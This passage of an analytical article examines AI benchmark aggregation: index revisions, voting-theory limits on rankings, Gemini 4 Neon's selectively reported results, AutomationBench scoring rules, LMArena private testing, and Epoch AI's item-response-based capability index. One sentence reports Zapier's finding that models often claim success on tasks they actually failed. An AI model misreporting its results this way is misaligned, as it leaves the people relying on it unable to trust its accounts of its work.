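杨 links the wider gap between Kimi and Opus 5.5 to the heavier weight on agentic tasks and to the move from public to private questions, which could matter if Kimi's old score came partly from training on public tests. But the largest gaps are on public tests. Kimi trails by 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 20.5 on FrontierCode and 16 on CritPt, which are private. FrontierCode, the only new private test, contributes 3.1 points to the overall gap. Even if the two models had been level on whatever it replaced, it would explain only about a third of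 the nine-point increase.

FrontierCode does not separate open-weight from proprietary models very clearly either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights are public, scored 28%, ahead of Argon. Earlier revisions also count against private tests as the main cause:

| Revision | New private tests | Models compared | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | None | GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 6 | 12 |
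| 4.1 to 4.3 | AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench | Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4.3 to 5 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 12 |

The starting scores for the first two pairs come partly from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. The gap doubled in June, when no new private tests were added, and grew by the fewest points when the private share rose most. With only three pairs of models, this is suggestive at best. A newly published test can also work like a private one for a while, because developers have had little time to train on it. This may apply to Terminal-Bench-Science, but hardly to HLE-Diamond, which draws on an older public exam.

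The choice of tests may also have suited some developers' priorities better than others'. Both OpenAI models in the table gained points, while the models from Google, Moonshot and Z.AI lost some. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The two new tests account for 6.8 points of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi, more than half of it, and most of those points come from Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research at a command line. According to Franzen, Kimi K3.1 Pro is strong in complex coding, financial analysis, 3D creation and software security, a list that doesn't include scientific research. This is consistent with Kimi's 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science and its first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Its 25.5% on FrontierCode, a coding test, fits less well.

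Harder tests and uneven abilities together seem the most likely explanation, with private questions contributing less. Nobody can settle the matter without Kimi's scores on the tests that version 5 removed. The new tests account for 6.8 of the nine additional points. The other two or so must come from the upgraded tests, removed tests on which Kimi had done better than Opus 5.5, or both.

The size of the gap also depends on the unit. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to follow capability over time on one continuous scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) used the Progress Index to report that Kimi had reached the level of an earlier American model within 93 days. It also reported a gap of 11 to 12 points on the Intelligence Index.

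### Tests as voters

Researchers had studied this problem well before 2026. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tests, and recalculated the ranking for different selections of tests. The 70 possible sets of four tests produced six different winners. They called this task selection bias. They also objected to averaging the scores, because it favours well-rounded models over those that do one thing extremely well, which may be what a user needs.

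In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) connected the problem to voting theory by treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages the scores, as the Intelligence Index does, and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each test. HELM, a large collection of language tests, is ordinal because it ranks models by how often they beat other models.

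Ordinal benchmarks run into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose there are at least three tests and three models, and the tests may rank the models in any order. One would want a combined ranking to meet three further conditions:

- No single test dictates the result.
- If every test puts one model above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two, and not on which other models take part.

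Arrow's theorem implies that no ordinal benchmark can satisfy all of these conditions. In practice it is usually the last one that fails. Take two models, A and B, and five tests. A beats B on three tests and B beats A on two, so A ranks first. Then a third model, C, joins:

| Tests | Order before | Order after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |

If the benchmark counts wins over all other models, A now has six wins (three over B and three over C) and B has seven (two over A and five over C). B takes first place, even though A still beats B on three of the five tests and C comes last with two wins. Zhang and Hardt give a similar example with nine tests, in which a fourth model breaks a tie between the first two.

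A weighted average of percentages avoids this problem because adding a new model does not change other models' scores. The Elo ratings in AA-Briefcase would bring the problem back into the Intelligence Index if Artificial Analysis did not freeze them.

Averages have a different weakness, since they depend on the margins on each test. Zhang and Hardt studied this by imagining that someone replaces some of a test's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact and a model would score p on the rest, then

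new score = α × old score + (1 − α) × p.

The order of the models on that test stays the same, but all the gaps shrink by the factor α. This has the same effect on the overall ranking as multiplying the test's weight by α. Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two tests, and B scores 70 and 75. A has the higher average, 75 to 72.5. If half the answers on the first test become random and guessing scores 25%, A's score there falls to 57.5 and B's to 47.5. B now has the higher average, 61.25 to 58.75, even though the order on each test is unchanged.

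To find out how common such reversals could be, Zhang and Hardt compared two properties of existing benchmarks. Diversity measures how much the tests disagree about the order of the models. For n tests and m models,

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m)).

A model's rank sum is the total of its ranks across all tests, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each rank sum and the average rank sum. With three models and three tests that all rank them in the same order, the rank sums are 3, 6 and 9, S is 18, and diversity is 0. If each model comes first, second and third once, all the rank sums are 6, S is 0, and diversity is 1.

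Sensitivity measures how far the overall ranking can move after changes that don't alter the order of models on each test. For averaged benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of random answers that would reverse the most pairs of models. For ordinal benchmarks, they searched for the set of weaker models that, if added, would most disturb the order at the top.

In both groups, the more diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for averaged benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and at most about 12% of its pairs could be reversed. OpenLLM, which includes mathematics, science and common-sense questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and about 54% of its pairs could be reversed.

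The Intelligence Index is probably closer to OpenLLM in this respect, since six different models led its nine tests at launch. Its makers could get more stable rankings by choosing tests that rank models similarly, but the index would then cover less. The revision to version 5 was also a much larger change than those in the study, because it added new kinds of work as well as changing the weights.

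Zhang and Hardt's figures describe the worst case, and their search could randomize nearly all the answers on a test, which practically removes the test. When at least half of the answers on every test had to stay intact, the share of OpenLLM pairs that could be reversed fell from 54% to 13%, but at least one of the 100 models could still move by about 45 places.

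## Tests a developer reports: the launch of Gemini 4 Neon

An index applies the same tests to every model. A developer launching a model can choose from dozens of tests and decide which results to publish. When Google released Neon on 18 November 2026, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presented it as a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. AiSeek's summary of the announcement gives these results, apart from one for a separate cybersecurity version:

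| Test or index | Kind of work | Result | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Office automation | 56.3% | First |
| Legal Research Bench | Legal research | – | First |
| Tax Agent Bench | US corporate tax | – | First |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Coding | 58.6 | First |
| Vals Index | Finance, coding, law and tax | – | Second |
| Agent Arena Index | Steerability (following a user's directions) | – | Second |
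| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Mixed | 61 | Third |
| RiemannBench | Science | 84.0% | – |
| HLE-Diamond | Academic questions | 71.3% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 70.5% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Command-line work | 65.2% | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 46.2% | – |
| SWE-sweep | Software engineering | 12.8% or 39.0%, depending on the harness | – |

Google itself reported Neon's third place on the Intelligence Index and two second places. Neon came first on three single tests and one specialised index, but on neither of the two broader indices.

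Neon's lead on the Coding Agent Index is also very small. Artificial Analysis gives it 59 points after rounding, gives Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 58 each, and describes the three as in line with one another. They differ more in cost, at $6.86 per task for Neon, $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

### Neon's rank on three indices

Neon also appears on LiveBench 2.0, a collection of tests from the company Abacus AI. Its overall score, like the other two in this table, combines several tests:

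| Index | Contents | Neon's score | Neon's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge | 61 | Third |
| Vals Index | Eight tests of finance, coding, legal and tax work | 69.23% | Third on 25 November |
| LiveBench 2.0 | Seven suites: long agentic work, coding, browser use, research, design, reasoning and data analysis | 87.4% | First |

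The Intelligence Index and the Vals Index have only one test in common, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Science and general knowledge make up half of the Intelligence Index, while the Vals Index includes neither. This difference matters even more for some of Neon's rivals, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is second on the Intelligence Index but eighth on the Vals Index.

Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) weights each sector by its share of US GDP: 8.0% for finance, 5.6% for the information sector (which stands in for coding), 1.2% for legal services, and 0.5% for accounting and tax preparation. These shares add up to 15.3%, so finance gets about 52% of the weight (8.0 / 15.3), and finance and coding together get 89%. Each sector's score is the average of its tests. The two Vals AI tests that Neon leads, Legal Research Bench and Tax Agent Bench, get about 7% of the weight. Vals AI calls the GDP weighting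 "a vast oversimplification" of how AI might affect the economy, but considers it a useful proxy.

Fable 5.2 leads the index with 70.06%, and the sector scores show why:

| Sector | Weight | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon | Index points in favour of Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 52.3% | 73.5 | 72.6 | 0.47 |
| Coding | 36.6% | 78.2 | 72.5 | 2.06 |
| Legal | 7.8% | 25.6 | 38.0 | −0.97 |
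| Tax | 3.3% | 32.1 | 54.9 | −0.75 |

Neon's lead of almost 23 points in tax adds three quarters of a point to its index score. Fable 5.2 gains more than that from a 10-point lead on a single coding test, Code Migration, in which models port software projects to other programming languages.

If all eight tests had equal weight, Neon would rank first among the 15 models whose separate scores Vals AI lists, with an average of 61.7. Carbon would be second with 61.0, and Fable 5.2 would fall to seventh with 58.1. But equal weights would make the single tax test count as much as either of the two finance tests, and a law firm and a bank could reasonably weight the tests differently and prefer different models.

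Google reported that Neon was second on the Vals Index, but on 25 November it was third, behind Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Vals AI's page has a view with only the best model from each laboratory, and Neon is second in that view because both models ahead of it are Anthropic's. A revision may also have changed the order. Vals AI's *The Public Standard for Real-World AI Benchmarks* (2026) listed Fable 5.2 at 71.31% and Sonnet 5.5 at 70.85% on 16 November, and both scores were more than a point lower nine days later. Neon trails Sonnet 5.5 by only 0.22 points, so a minor change in a test or its grading could have swapped them.

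The LiveBench result is less well documented. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) takes it from BenchLeader, a tracking site that read the LiveBench data on 20 November. The data is dated 6 November, twelve days before Neon's launch. Most likely, LiveBench released a new set of questions on 6 November and added Neon's score later, though Google could also have given LiveBench early access to the model.

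If the figures are right, Neon leads by 2.5 points, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 tied for second at 84.9%. Carbon is seventh with 83.3%, so about four points separate the top seven models. Faisal also reports leaders by suite, with Neon first in browser use and tied for first with Fable 5.2 in research.

### One benchmark name, several tests

Google reports a score of 56.3% for Neon on AutomationBench, while Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* lists it at 79.3%. Both scores put Neon first and appear to come from the same 657 private tasks, but Zapier and Artificial Analysis count success differently.

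In an example task published by Zapier, a company has just closed a deal with a customer named Meridian Corp, and the model must mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three companies with similar names. The spreadsheets include outdated exchange rates and an outdated customer category, and the rules for choosing the team are in an email that the model has to find. The model must also message a second team because the customer's parent company has an urgent support case.

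When the model stops, a program runs six checks. Three check that the model marked the correct deal as won, emailed the executive team with the right details, and emailed the support team. The other three check that it did not send the notice to any of three wrong teams.

Under Zapier's rule, a model passes only if all six checks succeed. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) divides the checks into objectives, which the model must achieve, and guardrails, which are already satisfied at the start and which the model must not break. The Meridian task has three of each, so the two rules would give these scores:

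| What the model does | Zapier | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Completes everything correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Forgets to email the support team | 0% | 67% |
| Only marks the deal as won | 0% | 33% |
| Completes everything, but also emails a wrong team | 0% | 0% |

The rules can therefore rank models differently. Suppose one model completes half its tasks perfectly and does nothing in the rest, while another achieves 80% of the objectives in every task and never breaks a guardrail. The first model scores 50% under both rules. The second scores 80% under Artificial Analysis' rule and 0% under Zapier's.

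Artificial Analysis also reports that Neon completed 94% of objectives when broken guardrails do not count against it. Neon therefore has scores of 94%, 79.3% and 56.3% on what seems to be one set of tasks. The strictest score is the most relevant to a company that wants to leave the work unsupervised. The tasks have nearly 12,000 checks, about 18 each, so a model can pass most of the checks and still fail many tasks. Zapier found that models often report success on tasks they have failed, which makes partial completion riskier than it looks from the 94% score.

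Neon leads under both rules, so the choice of rule does not explain its first place. It leads Carbon by 1.5 percentage points on AutomationBench-AA, but that benchmark has a weight of 5% in the Intelligence Index, so the lead adds less than a tenth of an index point.

Some of Zapier's results for separate business areas are closer still. Neon leads Argon in sales by 58.97% to 58.12%, a difference of one task out of 117. In support, Carbon leads Argon by 46% to 45%. Zapier says results typically vary by up to 1% between runs, so another run could reverse either order. Zapier also lists each model at the effort setting that scored highest in each area, which gives a model with more settings more chances to come first.

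Some scores in Zapier's ranking come from more than one model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 from certain steps, which the older Claude Opus 5 took over. Opus 5 was involved in 260 of the 657 tasks, and the pair scored 31.4%.

AutomationBench also has a public version. EvalScope's *AutomationBench* describes how to run its 600 tasks and an optional set of 200 simpler tasks, which are scored separately. Developers can study and train on these tasks, so a score on them is not comparable with either score from the private set.

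Scores on two more benchmarks in Google's list also require careful comparison. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as Terminal-Bench 4.0 but updated grading programs. Google reported 65.2% for Neon on 4.1, while Vals AI lists it at 61.6% on 4.0. On SWE-sweep, Neon scored three times as high in Google's own Antigravity software as in the mini-SWE harness.

### How many first places chance would produce

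Close rivals and a long list of tests make some first places almost inevitable. Suppose that six models are equally good, so that each has a one-in-six chance of leading any given test, and that the results of nine tests are independent. The probability that a particular model leads none of them is (5/6)⁹, so

P(leads at least one) = 1 − (5/6)⁹ ≈ 0.81.

Even if no model were better than any other, each developer would have an 81% chance of having a first place to advertise. With 20 tests, the chance rises to 97%. Vals AI alone runs 42 benchmarks, and with that many, each model would lead seven on average.

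Google's list also contains nine single tests, and Neon is first on three of them. If six models were equally good, a particular one would lead three or more tests only about 18% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the six would do so is much higher. There are 6⁹, or about 10.1 million, ways to distribute nine first places among six models, and every model gets two or fewer in only 1.6 million of them. At least one model would therefore lead three or more tests about 84% of the time, and its developer would have the most to announce.

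A model that trails on average and has only a 10% chance of leading each of nine tests still has a 61% chance of leading at least one.

Real tests are not independent. A model that does well on one coding test tends to do well on others. Correlation does not change the average number of first places, which is still 1.5 per model when six equal models take nine tests, but it concentrates them in fewer hands. In the extreme case, all nine tests produce the same order, and a given model leads either all of them or none. Its chance of leading at least one is then 1/6, or 17%. If the tests form three groups of three, with the same order within each group but independent orders between groups, the chance is

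1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 0.42.

Positive correlation between the tests therefore lowers the 81%, but specialisation can raise it. If every developer concentrates on a different kind of work and the list includes tests of each kind, every model could be certain to come first on at least one test.

The calculation also treats the models as equally good at every test, and the Vals AI scores show that they are not:

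| Test | Neon | Carbon | Argon | Hydrogen | Best model from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Research Bench | 56.3% | 55.8% | 54.8% | 53.8% | 53.4% (Meta's Wonder Full) |
| Tax Agent Bench | 54.9% | 51.8% | 49.2% | 52.3% | 44.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) |

Google's four models take the first four places on both tests. On the tax test, the weakest of the four is almost five points ahead of the best model from any other developer. Chance might explain Neon's half-point lead over Carbon in legal research, but it is unlikely to explain Google's lead in tax. The models probably share training data or methods that help with this kind of work. Neon's first places therefore partly reflect a real strength, but the two tests count for very little in the Vals Index.

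Testers also create more possible first places when they divide a benchmark into parts. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis rates Neon at 1700 Elo overall, below the 1812 that put Sonnet 5.5 first in October. But Neon leads Sonnet 5.5 by 1771 to 1726 on presentation quality, one component of the test. LiveBench's seven suites and Zapier's six business areas add more possible first places.

### Choosing the model as well as the test

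A developer can also try several versions of a model on one test. The best-known case is Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised a score that put Maverick second on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo. The advertised score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

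Meta had disclosed the difference in its announcement, though not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and it changed its rules. Anyone who chose Maverick because of its LMArena rank got a different model with the same name.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, published later that month, Singh and colleagues argued that the problem went beyond one model. They found that LMArena let some developers test many variants privately and publish only the scores they wanted. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

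Private testing can raise a score even if the variants are equally good. Every rating contains some random error, and the highest of many ratings is likely to have a large positive error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 equal variants will on average be rated about 15 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20 points. If the variants differ in quality, the developer also gains by finding the better ones, which is legitimate as long as it releases the variant it tested.

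LMArena disputed several of the paper's figures. It replied that private testing was open to all developers and helped them learn which models people prefer. Using private tests for that purpose is reasonable, since developers normally test products before release. New votes after the release also reduce the random part of the advantage if they replace or outweigh the earlier ones. Neither point resolves the objection to Maverick, whose advertised rating came from a model that Meta did not release.

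### Are the reported scores accurate?

If developers routinely exaggerated their scores, the choice of tests might be a minor concern. Epoch AI looked for such exaggeration by comparing published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own measurements for eight models released up to 2025:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
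| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's is statistically significant. The Mistral score comes from an outside evaluator, whose result Mistral endorsed. Developers reported the other seven scores themselves. Six of these are higher than Epoch AI's, and all seven together average 1.1 points higher. The gap could be due to slight exaggeration, more favourable settings or chance.

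Epoch AI's test would not have detected a small exaggeration, because its standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points meant that a difference had to exceed roughly four to six points to be significant. The comparison also includes only one model per developer, so it leaves out cases such as the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. And GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, whereas an agentic test gives developers more freedom in how they run a model, as the two SWE-sweep scores show.

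Even so, the comparison makes large-scale exaggeration on this test unlikely. Meta's GPQA score for Maverick was within 2.8 points of Epoch AI's, but the model's advertised LMArena rank was 30 places above the released version's. So the choice of what to test and report can mislead more than an inflated score. It is also harder to check, because an outsider who reruns the published tests still cannot see which results the developer left out.

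## Estimating one hidden ability: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Artificial Analysis has to run a model on all nine tests to place it on the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can use whatever scores already exist, even for models that were never run on the same test. It estimates how capable each model must be to have scored as it did, rather than averaging the scores. This capability is latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports ECI scores for 264 models.

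### A formula from school exams

The ECI borrows item response theory from educational testing. When students sit different exams, their marks are not directly comparable, because 60% on a hard paper may take more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory therefore estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adapts it to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions:

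performance = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Performance is the expected score, from 0 to 1. C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a more capable model should score higher.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope:

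| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model that rises from ECI 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is thus better at separating models near its own difficulty, but scores on it approach the maximum sooner. By the same formula, a model at ECI 170 should score 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would still have room for improvement.

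The formula alone does not change a ranking. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which all questions have the same slope. On a test set of online comments that every model had completed, the estimated abilities and the average scores correlated at 0.99 and ranked the models in the same order. The ECI can differ from a plain average mainly because its benchmarks have different slopes and its models have taken different tests.

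### Linking models that took different tests

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models count as capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as difficult if capable models do badly on them. Each definition depends on the other, but both capability and difficulty can be worked out because some models took several of the benchmarks.

Suppose an easy and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1, and one model has taken both, with 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The formula can be turned around to give

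C − D = ln(s / (1 − s)) / a,

where s is the score. The model's capability is therefore 10 points above the difficulty of the easy test and 10 points below that of the hard test, so the two difficulties are 20 points apart. Now take two models with one score each. X scored 80% on the easy test, which puts it 14 points above the easy test's difficulty. Y scored 40% on the hard test, 4 points below the hard test's difficulty and so 16 points above the easy one's. Y comes out two points ahead of X, although its only score is half as high.

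With a single linking model, the estimate is reliable only if that model is typical. If it were unusually good at the hard test, the test would look easier than it is, and Y's estimated capability would be too low. Epoch AI uses many linking models and also has to estimate the slopes, so it looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores.

Benchmark scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. An ECI score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

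Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's ECI can change when Epoch adds other models or benchmarks, even if the model's own scores stay the same. Two closely matched models could therefore swap places when a third is added, as in the ordinal benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt studied.

Before the fit, Epoch AI adjusts some scores. It counts the score expected from random guessing as 0% and, if a benchmark contains known errors, the best achievable score as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers, so a score of 57% on those tiers would count as 100%. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks with Elo-style ratings because they have no scale from 0 to 1. If a model has run at several effort settings, it takes the model's highest score on each benchmark, much as Zapier does.

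### Credible intervals and the four-score rule

The fit yields a range of plausible capability values for each model. The published ECI is the mean of these values, and the 90% credible interval runs from their 5th to their 95th percentile. If the formula and the other assumptions are right, there is a 90% probability that the model's capability lies in this interval. The interval does not account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong, for example because one number cannot describe a model.

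Epoch AI fixes the values of the two anchor models, so they have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro had an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so it was probably ahead of GPT-5 by between 1.5 and 8.4 points.

Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the intervals. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Each run of the new calculation produces thousands of possible sets of values, with one value per model in each set. The share of sets in which one model is ahead of another is the probability that the first model is more capable. This is more informative than checking whether two intervals overlap.

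A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after the adjustments. Scores near the extremes contain little information about capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 ECI points, while going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 7. Epoch AI assumes that scores near 0% or 100% also vary less by chance, which partly offsets this, but a score of 98% still gives an estimate of capability about 3.6 times less precise than a score of 50% does. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

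### Why one first place moves the estimate so little

If a model scores 50% on each of ten benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, its estimated capability is 145. If its developer then raises its score on one of them to 90%, the model may well take first place there, and a fit to that benchmark alone would estimate its capability at 167. But its average score across the ten rises only to 54%, and the estimate from all ten is 146.6.

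This calculation uses least squares, which finds the capability that minimizes the total squared difference between expected and actual scores. The first version of the index used the same method. The current version would give somewhat different numbers but the same pattern.

When the slopes differ, a first place can count for even less. Take two imaginary models with scores on WeirdML and ARC-AGI:

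| Model | WeirdML | ARC-AGI | Average | ECI from WeirdML alone | ECI from ARC-AGI alone | ECI from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 159.1 | 145.4 | 147.0 |
| Y | 60% | 65% | 62.5% | 150.5 | 148.3 | 148.7 |

X leads WeirdML by 15 percentage points and Y leads ARC-AGI by the same margin, so their averages are equal. Y's joint ECI estimate is still 1.7 points higher, because the benchmark with the steeper slope, here ARC-AGI, has more influence on the result. An ECI of 159 would fit X's WeirdML score exactly, but a model that capable should score about 95% on ARC-AGI, and X scored 50%. An ECI of 147 fits much better overall, missing the WeirdML score by 22 percentage points and the ARC-AGI score by 8.

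People choose the weights in the Intelligence Index, whereas the ECI derives them from the data. A benchmark counts for more in the ECI if its scores rise steeply with estimated capability and scatter little around the fitted curve. People still choose the benchmarks, and the method tends to give less weight to unusual ones. If a test measures a skill that has little to do with a model's other scores, the fit will give it a shallow slope or a lot of noise, and a lead on it will hardly affect the model's ECI score. Google's large lead on Vals AI's tax test would probably count for little if the ECI included that test.

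Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model can lead some benchmarks without having a higher ECI because the index reflects results across many benchmarks, and results on harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. A highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

A 50% score on a hard benchmark implies more capability than a 50% score on an easy one, but the formula gives no bonus for difficulty itself. A benchmark is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. Hard benchmarks are therefore the most informative for today's leading models, while easier ones are more useful for a small model that scores zero on all the hard ones.

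### Testing the method: the Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out and tests the method behind the ECI. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On their scale, which sets the difficulty of the common-sense reasoning test WinoGrande to zero, GPT-5's estimated ability was 2.65.

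One test was whether a single number per model could reproduce the scores. The fit explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. It was worse where developers seemed to have specialised. For example, Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, so one dimension may not be enough.

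Ho and colleagues ran a more demanding test using results from outside the index. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between estimated capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Six benchmarks did better than the combined estimate, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the combined estimate did.

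This is reasonable evidence that combining benchmarks captures something beyond the benchmarks. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, as do several of the benchmarks, so the evidence is weaker for other kinds of work. The current ECI also includes METR's results, so the same check would no longer be independent.

The paper also estimated that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A forecast made with data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because reasoning models arrived. The researchers used simulations to test whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without an acceleration. In the real data, it found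 a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just under the researchers' threshold of 2.

Ho and colleagues concede that their method uses benchmark averages rather than answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, as adding a near-copy of a test does in an ordinary average. Question-level data would help fix this. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, audits benchmarks question by question to find out which abilities they measure.

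### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

The Progress Index of October 2026 uses the same kind of method. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate of general capability across the company's own tests, and plots each model at its highest-scoring effort setting. The company uses the index to compare countries over time and to track the cost of reaching a given level of capability, but it still uses the weighted average to compare today's leading models.

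This division of labour makes sense because scores from a weighted average stop being comparable whenever its tests change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fits an item response model to Artificial Analysis' test results instead of using its index, because each revision rescales the index. The paper's data go back to April 2024 and cover 785 model versions. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, switched from the Intelligence Index to the ECI in November 2026 because version 5 of the Intelligence Index had scores only for the newest models. The chart now runs from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

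### Selective reporting and training for the test

Selective reporting can inflate an index that accepts incomplete data. The imaginary model averages 50% on ten benchmarks. If its developer published only its four best scores, and these averaged 56%, the estimate would rise from 145 to 147.4.

Epoch AI acknowledges that relying on developers' scores could bias the index. To counter this, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are favorable. Epoch AI lists 13 of the 59 benchmarks as its own evaluations, 32 as external leaderboards and 14 as developer-reported. The developer-reported benchmarks are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, on which today's leading models would score near the maximum. Selective reporting is therefore more likely to distort the estimates for older models than the current ranking of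 the leading models.

Epoch AI has a weaker answer to the complaint that developers optimise their models for benchmarks. It says that the ECI inherits this limitation and may overestimate some models. Using many benchmarks offers some protection, since tuning a model for a single test would change its ECI very little, as the example with ten benchmarks shows. But if many benchmarks reward similar skills, training for those skills would raise many scores at once, and it can be hard to tell whether that is gaming or a real improvement.

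### Does ten points always mean the same amount?

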